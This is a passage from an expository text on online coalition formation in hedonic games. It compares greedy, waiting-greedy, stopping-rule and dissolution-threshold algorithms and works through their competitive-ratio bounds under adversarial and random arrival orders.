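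Flammini and colleagues examine the two remaining values of c separately and find that greedy's exact ratio is the smaller of 1/(R(n−2)) and 1/(n−1). The second is smaller only when R is very close to 1. It comes from a star, in which n − 1 agents who are indifferent to one another arrive first and greedy leaves each of them alone. The last agent values everybody at 1 but can join only one of them. Greedy's partition has weight 1, while a single coalition of all agents would have weight n − 1. Something similar happens in the four-agent example when the agents arrive in the order b, c, d, a. Agent a can join either c or d but not both, so greedy gets half of the optimum.

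The guarantee depends on the requirement that a newcomer add at least 1. An earlier version of the work, *Online Coalition Structure Generation in Graph Games* (Flammini, Monaco and colleagues, 2018), let the greedy algorithm accept any positive gain and gave its ratio as at least 1/(R(n−1)). That bound is correct if all values are whole numbers, because any positive gain is then at least 1, but it can fail with fractions.

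Suppose that two groups of ten agents arrive alternately, starting with group A. The first two agents value each other at 1. Every later agent values those already present at 1.001 if they belong to her own group and at −1 if they belong to the other, except that a member of group B is indifferent to the member of A who arrived just before her. Each later agent then likes as many agents as she dislikes, so joining everyone else brings her a tiny gain. A greedy algorithm that accepts any gain puts all 20 agents together, for a weight of 1.09, while keeping the two groups separate would give 90.09. The algorithm achieves about 1/83 of the optimum, less than the promised 1/19.

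The threshold can also reduce welfare. In the game of the three employees, the smallest absolute averaged value is 2, so the threshold before rescaling is 2. If Ines arrives last, she adds only 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 to the team of Jonas and Mara. This is below the threshold, so greedy leaves her on her own and gets a welfare of 4, while admitting her would have given the optimal 5.

### Limits on the size and number of coalitions

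Rooms, teams and departments often have a maximum size, and a company may have a fixed number of them. These two limits have opposite effects on the welfare an algorithm can guarantee. In the table, α is the largest permitted coalition size and k is the largest permitted number of coalitions, both at least 2. The optimum is subject to the same limit as the algorithm.

| Restriction | Greedy secures | Limit for deterministic algorithms |
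|---|---|---|
| none | the smaller of 1/(R(n−2)) and 1/(n−1) | 1/(R(n−2)) |
| at most α members | 1/(2R(α−1)) | 1/(2R(α−1)) |
| at most α members, no negative values | 1/(αR) | roughly 1/(R(α−1)) |
| at most k coalitions | nothing | 0 |

With a limit on coalition size, the guarantee no longer depends on the number of agents. For coalitions of at most five and R = 3, it is 1/24 whether 100 or 10,000 agents arrive. Without the limit, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee more than 1/294 for 100 agents.

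Greedy now skips full coalitions. Let m be the number of agents it places in coalitions of two or more. A coalition of i such agents has weight at least i − 1, which is at least i/2 because i ≥ 2, so greedy's total weight is at least m/2. No two agents left alone have a positive value for each other, because the later one would have joined the earlier one. Every pair with a positive value therefore includes at least one of the m agents. Each of these has at most α − 1 companions in any permitted partition, so the optimum is at most Rm(α − 1), and greedy achieves at least 1/(2R(α − 1)) of it.

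The adversary can limit every deterministic algorithm to this fraction. Once the algorithm has put v and w together, 2(α−1) more agents arrive. Half of them value v at R and w at −R, and the other half do the reverse, so, as before, none of them can increase the algorithm's welfare. The optimum separates v from w and fills each coalition with the agents who value its original member at R, for a weight of 2R(α−1).

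If no value is negative and coalition size is unlimited, putting everyone together is optimal. A size limit makes even these games hard, because early arrivals can take up places that later ones need. Suppose that a coalition can have at most α members and that α agents arrive, each of whom values the one before her at 1 and the rest at 0. Greedy puts them all into one coalition, which is then full and has a weight of α − 1. Next, for each of its members, α − 1 new agents arrive who value her at R and everyone else at 0. They cannot join her, and greedy leaves each of them in a coalition of her own. Putting each of the first α agents in a separate coalition with the agents who value her at R would have produced a weight of Rα(α−1), so greedy achieves exactly 1/(αR) of that.

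When values can be negative, limiting the number of coalitions rules out any welfare guarantee. Suppose at most k coalitions are allowed and k + 1 agents arrive who are all indifferent to one another. At least two of them must share a coalition. The next agent values one of these two at 1, the other at −1 and everyone else at 0. The algorithm's welfare is 0 whichever coalition she joins. The optimum is 1, achieved by pairing her with the agent she likes and putting everyone else in a second coalition.

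The difference arises because an algorithm that faces only a size limit can always leave an agent alone until a suitable partner arrives. If the number of coalitions is fixed, the algorithm must eventually group agents with no known reason to be together, and the adversary can then choose later arrivals that make the grouping a poor one.

Flammini and colleagues prove that if the number of coalitions is fixed at some k of at least 3, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of the optimum unless P = NP, even when the whole game is known in advance. The proof uses the problem of colouring a graph's points with k colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. Each point is an agent, and two agents value each other at 1 if no edge joins them and at a large negative number if one does. If there are more than k agents, some partition has positive welfare exactly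 when such a colouring exists.

### If a fixed loss does not count

The ratios so far are strict, meaning they apply to every game, however small its optimum. But the proof for v and w relies on the possibility that the sequence ends after two agents, when only a weight of 1 is at stake. A company that expects to hire thousands may not care about a loss that small.

An algorithm has a non-strict competitive ratio of ρ if its weight is always at least ρ times the optimum minus b, for some constant b that is the same for all games. Under this definition, an algorithm could keep v and w apart, because b can cover the loss. The adversary can therefore start with a larger group of agents who all value one another at 1. The optimum for this group grows with the square of its size, so if the group is large enough, an algorithm that leaves everyone alone violates the guarantee. Once the algorithm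 puts two of them together, the adversary sends the agents who like one and dislike the other. For any fixed R and b, the guaranteed fraction therefore still shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

The result for limited coalition size does not change, because the adversary can repeat the whole construction any number of times. The algorithm's loss grows with each repetition until the constant no longer matters.

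The constant doesn't help algorithms that may form only k coalitions either. The adversary can send many copies of the last agent instead of one. The optimum then grows with the number of copies while the algorithm's welfare stays at 0, so the algorithm can't guarantee any fixed positive fraction of the optimum, even if all non-zero values are 1 or −1.

### Choosing at random

These limits all concern deterministic algorithms. A coin toss defeats the construction with v and w, because the adversary knows the algorithm but has to choose the game before seeing the result of the toss. Suppose the algorithm pairs v and w with probability 1/2 and places everyone after them greedily. If nobody else arrives, its expected weight is half of the optimum. If the other agents do arrive, v is free to receive them half of the time, so the expected weight is again at least half of the optimum.

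Flammini and colleagues ask whether randomized algorithms can do significantly better than deterministic ones in general, and Bullinger and Romen also leave this open. A standard technique from online algorithms gives a partial answer if the algorithm knows the range of values in advance.

1. Sort the positive values into classes: from 1 to just under 2, from 2 to just under 4, from 4 to just under 8, and so on up to R. The number of classes, q, is at most 1 + log₂ R.
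2. Before anyone arrives, pick one class at random. Pair each newcomer with a lone agent if their mutual value is in that class, and otherwise leave her alone.
3. Suppose that this produces m pairs. Any two agents whose value is in the chosen class include at least one of the 2m paired agents, because otherwise the later one would have joined the earlier one. The class therefore contains at most 2m(n−1) values.
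4. Values in the same class differ by less than a factor of 2. The m pairs therefore have at least 1/(4(n−1)) of the total weight of the class.
5. Each class has the same chance of being picked, so the expected weight is at least 1/(4q(n−1)) of all positive weight in the game. The optimum cannot exceed that positive weight.

For 20 agents and R = 1,000, there are ten classes and the random method's guarantee is 1/760, while no deterministic algorithm can guarantee more than 1/18,000. When R is small, greedy has the better guarantee. The random method's guarantee also holds only on average, and a single run achieves no welfare if it picks a class that contains no values.

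Randomization also helps in at least one related model. *The Power of Matching for Online Fractional Hedonic Games* (Bullinger, Romen and Schlenga, 2025) considers agents who average values instead of adding them. If the game is symmetric and every value is 0 or 1, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee more than 1/4 of the optimum, but a randomized one guarantees slightly more.

### The worst-off agent

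Cohen and Agmon (2025), in *Egalitarianism in Online Coalition Formation*, study how much utility an algorithm can guarantee the worst-off agent. If values may be negative, no algorithm, even a randomized one, has a positive competitive ratio for this objective, with or without limits on the size and number of coalitions.

A small game shows why randomization no longer helps. Agents 1 and 2 arrive first and value each other at 1. If nobody else arrives, they should be together. Otherwise, two more agents follow. Agent 3 values agent 1 at 1 and agent 2 at −1, agent 4 values agent 2 at 1 and agent 1 at −1, and agents 3 and 4 are indifferent to each other. The partition {1,3}, {2,4} then gives everybody 1, but if agents 1 and 2 are already together, agent 3 gets at most 0 in any coalition available to her.

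A coin toss gets one such group right half of the time. But suppose ten groups arrive one after another, agents are indifferent to members of other groups, and agents 3 and 4 appear at random in each group. The optimum gives everyone a utility of 1. To leave everyone with positive utility, the algorithm has to guess correctly for all ten groups, because a single wrong guess leaves somebody with 0 or less. Its chance of success is at most 1 in 1,024, and every further group halves it. Total welfare is much less sensitive to wrong guesses, since an algorithm that handles half of the groups correctly still achieves a good part of the optimal total.

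Cohen and Agmon also prove that ruling out negative values does not help if coalitions have a maximum size. When only pairs may form, the same game gives this result with every −1 replaced by 0. If agents 1 and 2 are together, their coalition is full, and agents 3 and 4 get no value from anyone still available.

Without negative values or a size limit, putting all agents in a single coalition is also best for the worst-off agent. Cohen and Agmon consider this unrealistic because, for example, a hospital administrator cannot put all the doctors into one department and leave the others without staff. They therefore require at least two coalitions. An algorithm can then guarantee a positive fraction of the optimum, and no algorithm, randomized or deterministic, guarantees more than a naive randomized rule.

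## Does it help if agents arrive in random order?

The limits in the previous section depend on the order in which agents arrive. In the game with v and w, who value each other at 1, greedy placement does badly because they arrive before everyone else. If the same agents arrive in random order, it puts v and w together only when they are the first two to arrive, which for 20 agents has a chance of 1 in 190. Otherwise v ends up with someone who values her at R, and all later arrivals who value her at R join them. On average, greedy placement obtains more than half of the optimum, however large R is.

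Bullinger and Romen study this model in general. An adversary still chooses the number of agents and all their values, but every order of arrival is equally likely, and the adversary can no longer choose later agents in response to the algorithm's decisions. The competitive ratio is now the expected welfare divided by the maximum welfare, in the worst game. The algorithm doesn't need to make random choices.

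The guarantee is an average over all orders, so an unlucky order can still be as bad as before. The model suits a manager who can shuffle a pile of applications better than a company that hires all its engineers first and its sales staff later.

### Greedy secures a fraction of order 1/n²

The greedy algorithm in this section accepts any positive gain, whereas the previous section's version required a gain of at least 1. As before, W is the total weight of the edges inside coalitions, which is half the welfare, and P is the total weight of all positive edges.

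Any two agents are the first two to arrive with probability 2/(n(n−1)). If they like each other, greedy pairs them, and later arrivals never reduce W. The expected value of W is therefore at least 2P/(n(n−1)). No partition has W above P, so greedy achieves at least 2/(n(n−1)) of the optimum in expectation. This fraction is small, but unlike the guarantees for the worst order, it doesn't depend on the size of the values.

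Bullinger and Romen show that the guarantee cannot be much better. In their game, a and b value each other at 1. There are also k decoys for a and k for b, and each decoy and its target value each other at ε. All other pairs value each other at −1. If ε is small, the best partition pairs a with b and leaves everyone else alone.

Suppose that a arrives before b. If one of a's decoys also arrives before b, she and a end up together: either a finds her waiting and joins her, or she joins a. Agent b would then gain 1 − 1 = 0 by joining them, so she stays away. The good pair therefore forms only if a comes first and b second among a, b and a's k decoys, which has a probability of 1/((k+2)(k+1)). The case where b arrives before a is the same with b's decoys. Altogether, the good pair forms with probability

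2/((k+1)(k+2)) = 2/(k² + 3k + 2).

If it doesn't form, W is at most 2ε, which the adversary can make arbitrarily close to 0. The game has n = 2k + 2 agents, so greedy's fraction of the optimum falls to 8/(n(n+2)). With 20 agents this is 1/55, while the general guarantee is 1/190. Both are of order 1/n².

Bullinger and Romen's proof of the guarantee mistakenly treats all pairs who like each other as equally likely to be the first such pair present. With k = 2 there are five such pairs, so greedy would form the good pair with probability at least 1/5, but the true probability is 1/6. The argument from the first two arrivals avoids this problem and gives a guarantee of the same order of magnitude.

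The decoys work because the greedy algorithm accepts even a tiny gain. Bullinger and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to every algorithm, randomized or not, that always adds a newcomer to an existing coalition when this raises welfare. To do better, an algorithm must sometimes leave a newcomer on its own even when adding it to a coalition would raise welfare.

### Leaving the first half alone

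Suppose n is even and the algorithm knows n. A simple way to turn down gains is to leave the first n/2 agents alone, then let the i-th agent of the second half pair up only with the i-th agent of the first half, provided they like each other. Any two agents get the chance to pair up with probability 1/(n−1), so the expected weight is P/(n−1). This rule collects the positive weight of all n/2 pairs in a random matching, whereas greedy's guarantee counts only one random pair.

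The rule ignores the size of the values, so an agent may have to pass over an excellent partner for a mediocre one. Bullinger and Romen's waiting greedy algorithm also leaves the first half of the agents on their own, but places everyone in the second half greedily, in coalitions of any size. This could do harm, since an agent placed early may take a partner whom a later agent needs more. The following argument shows that the guarantee still holds.

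1. Fix which agents are in the first half. Take an agent j in the second half and rank the first-half agents she likes, from most to least.
2. Suppose j is the i-th agent to arrive in the second half. At most i − 1 agents from the first half have company by then, so at least one of j's top i is still alone. She therefore adds at least the value of her i-th favourite, or at least 0 if she likes fewer than i of them.
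3. Agent j is equally likely to arrive in each of the n/2 places. On average she adds at least 2/n times the total positive weight between her and the first half.
4. Summed over the second half, the expected W is at least 2/n times the positive weight between the two halves. Any two agents are in different halves with probability n/(2(n−1)), so on average this is at least P/(n−1).

Waiting greedy therefore achieves at least 1/(n−1) of the optimal welfare. For even n, a maximum-weight matching has the same guarantee when the game is known in advance. Bullinger and Romen state the weaker bound 1/(2n) because they count each pair's weight once in the algorithm's welfare but twice in the optimum's.

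The decoys show that this analysis is nearly tight. Waiting greedy forms the good pair if a and b arrive in different halves and, in the second half, no decoy reaches the waiting agent before the other member of the pair does. Bullinger and Romen calculate that this happens with probability 1/(k+1), or 2/n. With 20 agents, the algorithm forms the good pair one time in ten, compared with one time in 55 for greedy.

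### When nobody knows how many agents will come

To run waiting greedy, one must know when half of the agents have arrived. If the total is unknown, Bullinger and Romen divide the arrivals into phases of 2, 4, 8, 16 agents and so on, and run the algorithm separately in each phase. With 100 agents, the first five phases are complete after 62 arrivals. The other 38 agents fall into a phase meant for 64, so the first 32 of them stay alone at first and the algorithm places only the last six greedily.

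The same trick works for any algorithm that must be given an even n in advance, and it reduces the guarantee by at most a factor of 32. The last complete phase contains at least a quarter of all agents, who form a random sample because the arrival order is random. When n is at least 7, any two agents are both in the sample with probability at least 1/32. The best partition, restricted to the sample, therefore keeps at least 1/32 of its welfare on average. An algorithm that secures a fraction c of the optimum in each phase secures at least c/32 overall. Bullinger and Romen check smaller games separately.

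For waiting greedy, this bound is too low, because it counts only one phase and ignores the better guarantees that hold in small games. In a phase with s agents, waiting greedy secures at least 1/(s−1) of the positive weight within the phase, and that weight is P·s(s−1)/(n(n−1)) on average. The phase therefore contributes at least s·P/(n(n−1)) to the expected weight. The complete phases together contain at least (n−1)/2 agents, so their contributions add up to at least P/(2n), which is about half of what waiting greedy guarantees when it knows n.

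### A better guarantee can mean a worse result

In the four-agent example, ab = 1, ac = ad = 3, bc = bd = −3 and cd = 0, so the maximum welfare is 12. The table gives the average welfare of the two algorithms for each possible pair of first arrivals.

| First two to arrive | Probability | Greedy | Waiting greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1/6 | 2 | 12 |
| a and one of c, d | 1/3 | 12 | 4 |
| b and one of c, d | 1/3 | 9 | 9 |
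| c and d | 1/6 | 6 | 6 |
| Expected welfare | | 25/3 | 22/3 |

If *a* and *b* arrive first, greedy pairs them at once, and *c* and *d* can then no longer join *a*. Waiting greedy leaves *a* unpaired, so *c* and *d* can both join her. But if *a* and *c* arrive first, greedy correctly pairs them, and *d* joins later. Waiting greedy keeps *a* and *c* apart. If *b* then arrives next, she joins *a*, and the final welfare under waiting greedy is 2. If *d* arrives next instead, she joins *a*, but *c* stays alone, and the welfare is 6.

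Waiting does more harm than good here because a is twice as likely to arrive first with c or d as with b. Greedy obtains 25/36 of the optimum on average, about 69%, and waiting greedy obtains 22/36, about 61%. Waiting greedy has the better guarantee because it limits the loss in games with many decoys, but this game has too few agents for that to matter.

Not knowing the number of agents reduces welfare much more here. The version with phases treats the first two arrivals as a complete phase and then leaves each of the next two alone, because its second phase is designed for four agents. Its expected welfare is 7/3, about 19% of the optimum.

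### A stopping rule for one outstanding pair

Greedy, waiting greedy and the version with phases all do badly in the game with decoys. But this game cannot be used to prove that no algorithm achieves more than a fraction of order 1/n of the optimum, because Bullinger and Romen give an algorithm that obtains a constant fraction whenever one pair accounts for a constant share of the optimum.

The algorithm adapts the solution to the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order, must accept or reject each one on the spot, and wants to hire the best. The usual solution is to reject a fixed share of the candidates and then accept the first who is better than all the earlier ones. Similarly, the algorithm leaves a fixed number of agents on their own, then picks the first newcomer who forms a more valuable pair with someone present than any pair among the earlier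 agents. If the two like each other, it puts them together. All other agents stay on their own.

Suppose first that no two pairs have the same value. When k agents are present, the most recent arrival belongs to the best pair among them with probability 2/k. Call this a record. Records at different arrivals are independent of one another. The algorithm finds the best pair of all if exactly one record occurs after it starts to look, because the last record is always the arrival that completes the best pair. If it starts to look at the s-th arrival, the probability of exactly one record is

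(s−1)(s−2)/(n(n−1)) · [2/(s−2) + 2/(s−1) + … + 2/(n−2)].

The fraction in front is the probability that no record occurs from the s-th arrival on, and the bracket adds up the odds of a record at each of those arrivals. By a theorem of F. Thomas Bruss, the best s is the largest one for which the bracket is at least 1. In large games, the algorithm therefore leaves about the first 61% of agents alone and succeeds with probability about 1/e, or 37%. With 20 agents, it leaves the first 12 alone and succeeds with probability about 39%.

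Ties between values do not lower the stopping rule's chance of finding the best pair, as long as that pair is unique, because they only remove some of the false alarms. In the 20-agent game with decoys, the rule therefore finds the good pair at least 39% of the time, compared with 10% for waiting greedy and less than 2% for greedy.

If the best pair accounts for a share λ of the maximum welfare, the rule guarantees about λ/e of the optimum. The phases extend the rule to an unknown number of agents, but Bullinger and Romen's bound for that case is 32 times smaller. In other games the rule can perform very poorly because it forms at most one pair per phase. If all n agents value one another at 1, greedy puts them all in one coalition and reaches the optimum, while a single pair achieves only 2/(n(n−1)) of it.

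### The gap between 1/n and 1/3

When agents arrive in random order, the best proven guarantee is a fraction of the optimal welfare of order 1/n, where n is the number of agents. Nobody has shown that this fraction must shrink as n grows. The strictest known upper bound is 1/3, which applies to algorithms that don't know n and comes from online matching, where only pairs may form.

A limit for matching doesn't automatically apply to coalition formation, since larger coalitions might do better than pairs. Bullinger and Romen extend the limit to coalition formation by using games in which larger coalitions cannot do better. In these games, the positive edges form a graph without cycles, and every other pair has a negative value that outweighs the sum of all positive values in the game. Any three agents then include a pair with a negative value, so even one coalition of three or more makes the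 welfare of the whole partition negative.

In these games, any limit on matching algorithms also applies to all coalition formation algorithms. Given any coalition formation algorithm, we can copy its decisions until it would first put three agents together, then place that newcomer and each later arrival in its own coalition. This produces a matching with at least as much welfare on average. So if no matching algorithm can secure more than 1/3, no coalition formation algorithm can either.

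Bullinger and colleagues prove the matching limit in their work on agents who average values. Their adversary can't react to the algorithm's decisions, so they create a dilemma by using two kinds of game that look the same at first. In a star, a central agent a has many admirers, whose values for her differ by large factors, such as 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000. Nearly all the achievable welfare comes from pairing her with the admirer who values her most. A double star has a second centre, b, with admirers of her own, and the two centres value each other far more than anyone else. The algorithm cannot distinguish the two kinds of game until both centres have arrived.

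The algorithm also has to be ready for arrivals to stop at any time. Suppose that after every arrival in a star, an algorithm has formed the best pair so far with probability exactly 1/3. It gains essentially nothing by pairing a with anyone but her best admirer so far. Let k be the number of agents present, counting only a and her admirers.

1. With probability 1 − 2/k, the k-th arrival is not in the best pair, and the algorithm has then already formed that pair with probability 1/3. To keep the total at 1/3, it must form the best pair at the k-th arrival with probability 1/3 − (1 − 2/k)/3 = 2/(3k).
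2. Let h(k) be the probability that a has a partner by now. She can have found one earlier only if she was not the last to arrive, so h(k) = 2/(3k) + (1 − 1/k)·h(k−1).
3. Since h(1) = 0, this gives h(k) = 2/3 − 2/(3k).

Once many admirers have arrived, *a* is therefore already taken with probability almost 2/3. If the game turns out to be a double star, *a* is still free when *b* arrives only about a third of the time. Bullinger and colleagues prove that any algorithm that beats 1/3 in stars must commit *a* at least about two-thirds of the time, so no algorithm, even a randomized one, can beat 1/3 in both kinds of game.

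The proof fails if the algorithm is given the number of agents in advance, because it can then wait. For that case, Tomer Ezra and colleagues found an algorithm in 2022 that achieves almost 5/12 of the value of the best matching in large games.

For matching with an unknown number of agents, an algorithm can achieve 1/3 in large games. It leaves the first three agents alone. When each later agent arrives, it computes the best matching among everyone present, ignoring existing pairs, and pairs the newcomer with her partner in that matching if the partner is still free. In the version that Bullinger and colleagues presented in May 2026, this best matching may split an agent between several partners, and the algorithm draws one of them at random. It also randomly removes some unpaired agents from consideration, so that every agent has the same chance of being free. That chance falls towards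 1/3 but stays above it.

To see why this secures about 1/3, let M be the weight of the best matching in the whole game. When t agents are present, the best matching among them has an expected weight of at least M·t(t−1)/(n(n−1)), because each pair of the overall best matching is present with that probability. The newcomer's share of it is 2/t on average, since each pair has two members and any of the t agents is equally likely to be the last. Over all arrivals, the proposed pairs therefore have an expected weight of at least

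M · [2/(n(n−1))] · (1 + 2 + … + (n−1)) = M,

apart from a small loss for the first three agents. Each proposal succeeds with a probability of just over 1/3.

The matching lemma implies that the algorithm also achieves about 1/(3n) of the optimal welfare in coalition formation, which does not improve the order of magnitude. The 2026 version determines the best possible ratio for agents who average values, but the gap for agents who add them remains open.

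The result does narrow the search for harder games. In any game where the best matching achieves a constant share of the maximum welfare, the matching algorithm secures a constant fraction of that maximum. This includes the games with decoys and all the games without cycles used in the proof above, so none of them can yield a limit that shrinks as n grows. Such a limit would need games in which nearly all of the welfare comes from large coalitions. Large coalitions alone are not enough, because if the agents belong to two groups, with a value of 1 within each group and −1 between them, greedy sorts them perfectly in any arrival order.

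Bullinger and Romen conjecture that no algorithm can secure a constant fraction in all games. They leave open whether unlimited computing power would allow anything better than order 1/n. A fast algorithm is unlikely to do much better. If one did, anyone who knew the whole game could shuffle the agents, run the algorithm on them, and do better than the hardness result for known preferences allows.

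## Does it help if coalitions can be broken up, or if utilities are averaged?

Random arrival weakens the adversary. Bullinger and Romen also study a model that keeps the adversary at full strength but lets the algorithm undo some of its decisions.

### What free dissolution allows

When an agent arrives, the algorithm may place her in an existing coalition or in a coalition of her own, as before. Under free dissolution, it may also break one existing coalition into single agents and put the newcomer with one of them. The other members end up alone, and the algorithm loses all of the coalition's welfare.

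The algorithm still cannot move an agent from one coalition to another, merge two coalitions or split a coalition into smaller groups. Two agents share a coalition at the end only if the later one joined the earlier one's coalition on arrival and the algorithm has not dissolved that coalition since. A decision to keep two agents apart is therefore permanent. Bullinger and Romen require a dissolved coalition to break up into single agents because an algorithm that could split coalitions freely and knew the number of agents could keep everybody together until the last arrival and then divide them optimally.

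Even this limited power defeats the adversary that first sends v and w, who value each other at 1, and then agents who value v at R and w at −R. If R is greater than 1, an algorithm that has paired v with w can break up the pair when the third agent arrives and put her with v. Later agents can then join them, which gives the optimal partition.

### Greedy breaks up too much or too little

The greedy algorithm can now dissolve coalitions, and it chooses whichever permitted option raises welfare most. Suppose first that it may form only pairs. Twenty agents arrive one after another, and each assigns a nonzero value only to the agents who arrive just before and just after her. The first two agents value each other at 1, the second and third at 1.01, the third and fourth at 1.02, and so on up to 1.18. Each newcomer is worth slightly more to the previous agent than that agent's current partner,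 so greedy breaks the existing pair every time to form a new one. It ends with one pair worth 1.18, while the best matching has ten pairs worth 10.9 in total.

With smaller increments, greedy's share of the best matching's value falls to 2/n for an even number n of agents. It cannot fall further, because greedy's matching is always worth at least as much as the best pair among the agents present. When the later member of that pair arrives, greedy can break up the earlier member's pair and match the two, and it does something else only if the result is at least as good. The best matching has at most n/2 pairs, so it is worth at most n/2 times as much as the best pair, and greedy's matching is worth at least 2/n of that matching's value.

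If coalitions can have any size, greedy simply puts the whole row together, which is optimal. But its general guarantee is weaker, because up to n(n−1)/2 pairs can contribute to the optimum and greedy may again hold only the value of the best one. Bullinger and Romen show that its fraction of the optimum can indeed be of order 1/n². A version of their game with 20 agents has a leader, nine followers and ten latecomers, who arrive in that order and have these values:

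- 1 for the leader and the first follower, and 0.1 for the leader and each other follower
- 1 for each follower and each latecomer
- −10 for the leader and each latecomer
- 0 for every other pair

Greedy puts the leader and all nine followers together, for a weight of 1.8. A latecomer who joined them would change the weight by 9 − 10 = −1. Breaking up the coalition to pair her with a follower would reduce the weight from 1.8 to 1, so every latecomer stays alone. The optimum puts everyone except the leader together, for a weight of 90, so greedy gets 1/50 of the optimum. In larger versions of the game, greedy's fraction is 8/n².

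### A threshold for breaking a pair

The dissolution threshold algorithm forms only pairs. A newcomer may join a lone agent, or break an existing pair and join one of its members if the new pair is worth at least t times as much as the old one. The algorithm takes the permitted option that raises the total weight most, and leaves the newcomer on her own if none raises it. Bullinger and Romen use t = 1 + √2/2, about 1.707.

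In the four-agent example, ab = 1, ac = ad = 3, bc = bd = −3 and cd = 0. If the agents arrive in the order a, b, c, d, the two algorithms do the following:

| Arrival | Threshold algorithm | Greedy with dissolution |
|---|---|---|
| a | a starts alone | a starts alone |
| b | b joins a | b joins a |
| c | c breaks the pair and joins a, since 3 is more than 1.707 | c breaks the pair and joins a, since 3 is more than 1 |
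| d | d would have to be worth 5.12 to a, so she stays alone | d joins a and c |
| Welfare | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Without dissolution, greedy gets 2 in this arrival order. With dissolution, greedy does at least as well as the threshold algorithm in every arrival order of this game, because it can form the coalition of three. The threshold algorithm has the better guarantee in large games. In the game with the leader, the threshold algorithm gets 9 out of 90, five times as much as greedy, because most of the followers are still alone when the latecomers arrive.

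We can see what the algorithm guarantees by comparing the value of each pair {a, b} in the best matching, where b arrives after a, with the values of the pairs the algorithm forms.

1. If a is alone when b arrives, the algorithm puts b in a pair worth at least as much as {a, b}. If a is in a pair that b may break, then a's current pair and b's new pair are together worth at least as much as {a, b}. If a is in a pair that b may not break, that pair is worth more than 1/t of {a, b}. In each case, charge the value of {a, b} to the pairs just named. They all contain a or b, and {a, b} is worth at most t times their total.
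2. A pair has two members, so it carries at most two charges. When a newcomer breaks a pair, one member goes on to a more valuable pair and takes her charge with her. A broken pair therefore keeps at most one charge.
3. Behind each final pair there is a chain of broken pairs, each worth at most 1/t of the next. Together they are worth at most 1/t + 1/t² + … = 1/(t−1) times the final pair.
4. The best matching is therefore worth at most t·(2 + 1/(t−1)) times the algorithm's matching.

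If t is close to 1, the chains of broken pairs can be very long, as in the row of 20 agents, but a large t makes the algorithm reject pairs that are much better than the ones it has. The factor in step 4 is 6 for t = 2 and reaches its minimum of 3 + 2√2 at t = 1 + √2/2. With this t, the algorithm guarantees at least 1/(3 + 2√2), or about 17.2%, of the value of the best matching. Andrew McGregor found this threshold in 2005 for a problem in which the edges of a graph arrive one at a time, and Bullinger and Romen adapted the proof to arriving agents.

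### Why no deterministic matching algorithm does better

Ashwinkumar Badanidiyuru Varadaraja proved a matching upper limit in 2011, in work on sellers who can buy back what they have sold. Bullinger and colleagues use the same argument. Suppose an algorithm always secures a fraction β of the best matching, and let x_1 be the value of its first pair. The adversary sends newcomers who each like only one member of the current pair, alternating between the two members and raising the value of the offers in tiny steps. The algorithm must eventually accept one, because otherwise the offers would grow without limit while the value of its own matching stayed the same. The accepted offer, worth x_2, becomes the new pair, and the adversary starts again.

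Consider the moment just before the algorithm gives up its i-th pair, worth x_i, for one worth x_(i+1). Both members could be with their latest newcomers, for almost 2x_(i+1) in total. Each earlier switch left one agent behind, and she could be with a newcomer worth almost as much as the offer that the algorithm accepted at that point. Up to tiny errors, the guarantee therefore requires

x_i ≥ β·(x_(i+1) + x_2 + x_3 + … + x_(i+1)).

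(An algorithm that switches before both members have such an offer gains almost nothing, and if it keeps doing so it builds a row like the one that defeats greedy.) Write S_i for x_2 + … + x_i. Since x_i = S_i − S_(i−1), the condition becomes

2β·S_(i+1) ≤ (1+β)·S_i − S_(i−1).

If the sums grow by a constant factor r, this means 2βr² − (1+β)r + 1 ≤ 0. Such an r exists only if (1+β)² ≥ 8β, which for β between 0 and 1 means β ≤ 3 − 2√2 = 1/(3+2√2). For any larger β, the growth factor must shrink by at least a fixed amount in each round until the sums start to fall, which is impossible because every x_i is positive. When β = 3 − 2√2, r is 1 + √2/2, the threshold that the algorithm uses.

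The argument works only if the adversary can predict the algorithm. Bullinger and Romen report that randomized algorithms can achieve more than 1/(3+2√2) of the best matching's value, but nobody knows the best possible ratio for them.

### Coalitions of any size

A maximum-weight matching has at least 1/n of the optimal welfare, so the threshold algorithm achieves at least 1/((3+2√2)n) of the optimum. If the number of agents is even, n − 1 can replace n. With 100 agents, the threshold algorithm guarantees about 1/577 of the optimum, while the greedy algorithm can fall to 1/1,250. With 20 agents, the threshold algorithm guarantees about 1/111, however widely the values vary. This is already better than the limit of 1/180 without dissolution for values between 1 and 10 in absolute value.

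Larger coalitions cannot improve the guarantee by more than a constant factor. Bullinger and Romen prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee more than 12/n. Their proof uses an adversary who makes each newcomer matter far more than everyone before her.

1. As long as the algorithm has formed only pairs and single agents, the i-th agent to arrive values one member of each existing pair at −n^i and everyone else at n^i.
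2. If the algorithm adds her to a pair, her two values cancel and the weight does not rise. From then on, the adversary sends only agents with value 0 for everyone. The algorithm is left with its earlier pairs, whose total weight is at most slightly more than n^(i−1). Pairing the i-th agent with someone she likes would have given n^i.
3. If the algorithm never forms a coalition of three, its final weight is at most slightly more than n^n, because the last agent can be in only one pair and all earlier values are much smaller. She dislikes at most half of the others. A coalition of her and everyone she likes has a weight of roughly n^n·n/2, even after subtracting the dislikes among its members.

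The number 12 comes from loose rounding. In large games, the same adversary limits every deterministic algorithm, even one with unlimited computing power, to a fraction close to 2/n.

### When agents average their values

In a fractional hedonic game, an agent's utility is the sum of her values for the other members divided by the size of the coalition, counting herself. If 100 agents all value one another at 1, each gets 0.99 when they are all together and 0.5 in a pair. If values are summed instead, each gets 99 and 1. Splitting into pairs therefore reduces each agent's utility by about half with averaging and by about 99% with sums.

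The matching lemma implies that the best matching achieves at least half of the optimal welfare, however many agents there are. If a coalition in the optimal partition has c members and total edge weight w, its welfare is 2w/c, because each edge counts for two agents and both divide by c. By the lemma, its members can form pairs with a total weight of at least w/c. A pair's welfare equals its weight, since each member gets half of it, so these pairs have at least half of the coalition's welfare. Pairing the members of every coalition this way gives a matching with at least half of the optimal welfare.

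This bound is tight. In a star where the central agent and each of m others value each other at 1, and the others are indifferent to one another, the whole group has a welfare of 2m/(m+1), which approaches 2 as m grows. The best pair has a welfare of 1. In the four-agent example, {a,c,d} now has a welfare of 4 and {a,c} has 3, so the threshold algorithm gets three quarters of the optimum instead of half.

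### Averages and the worst order of arrival

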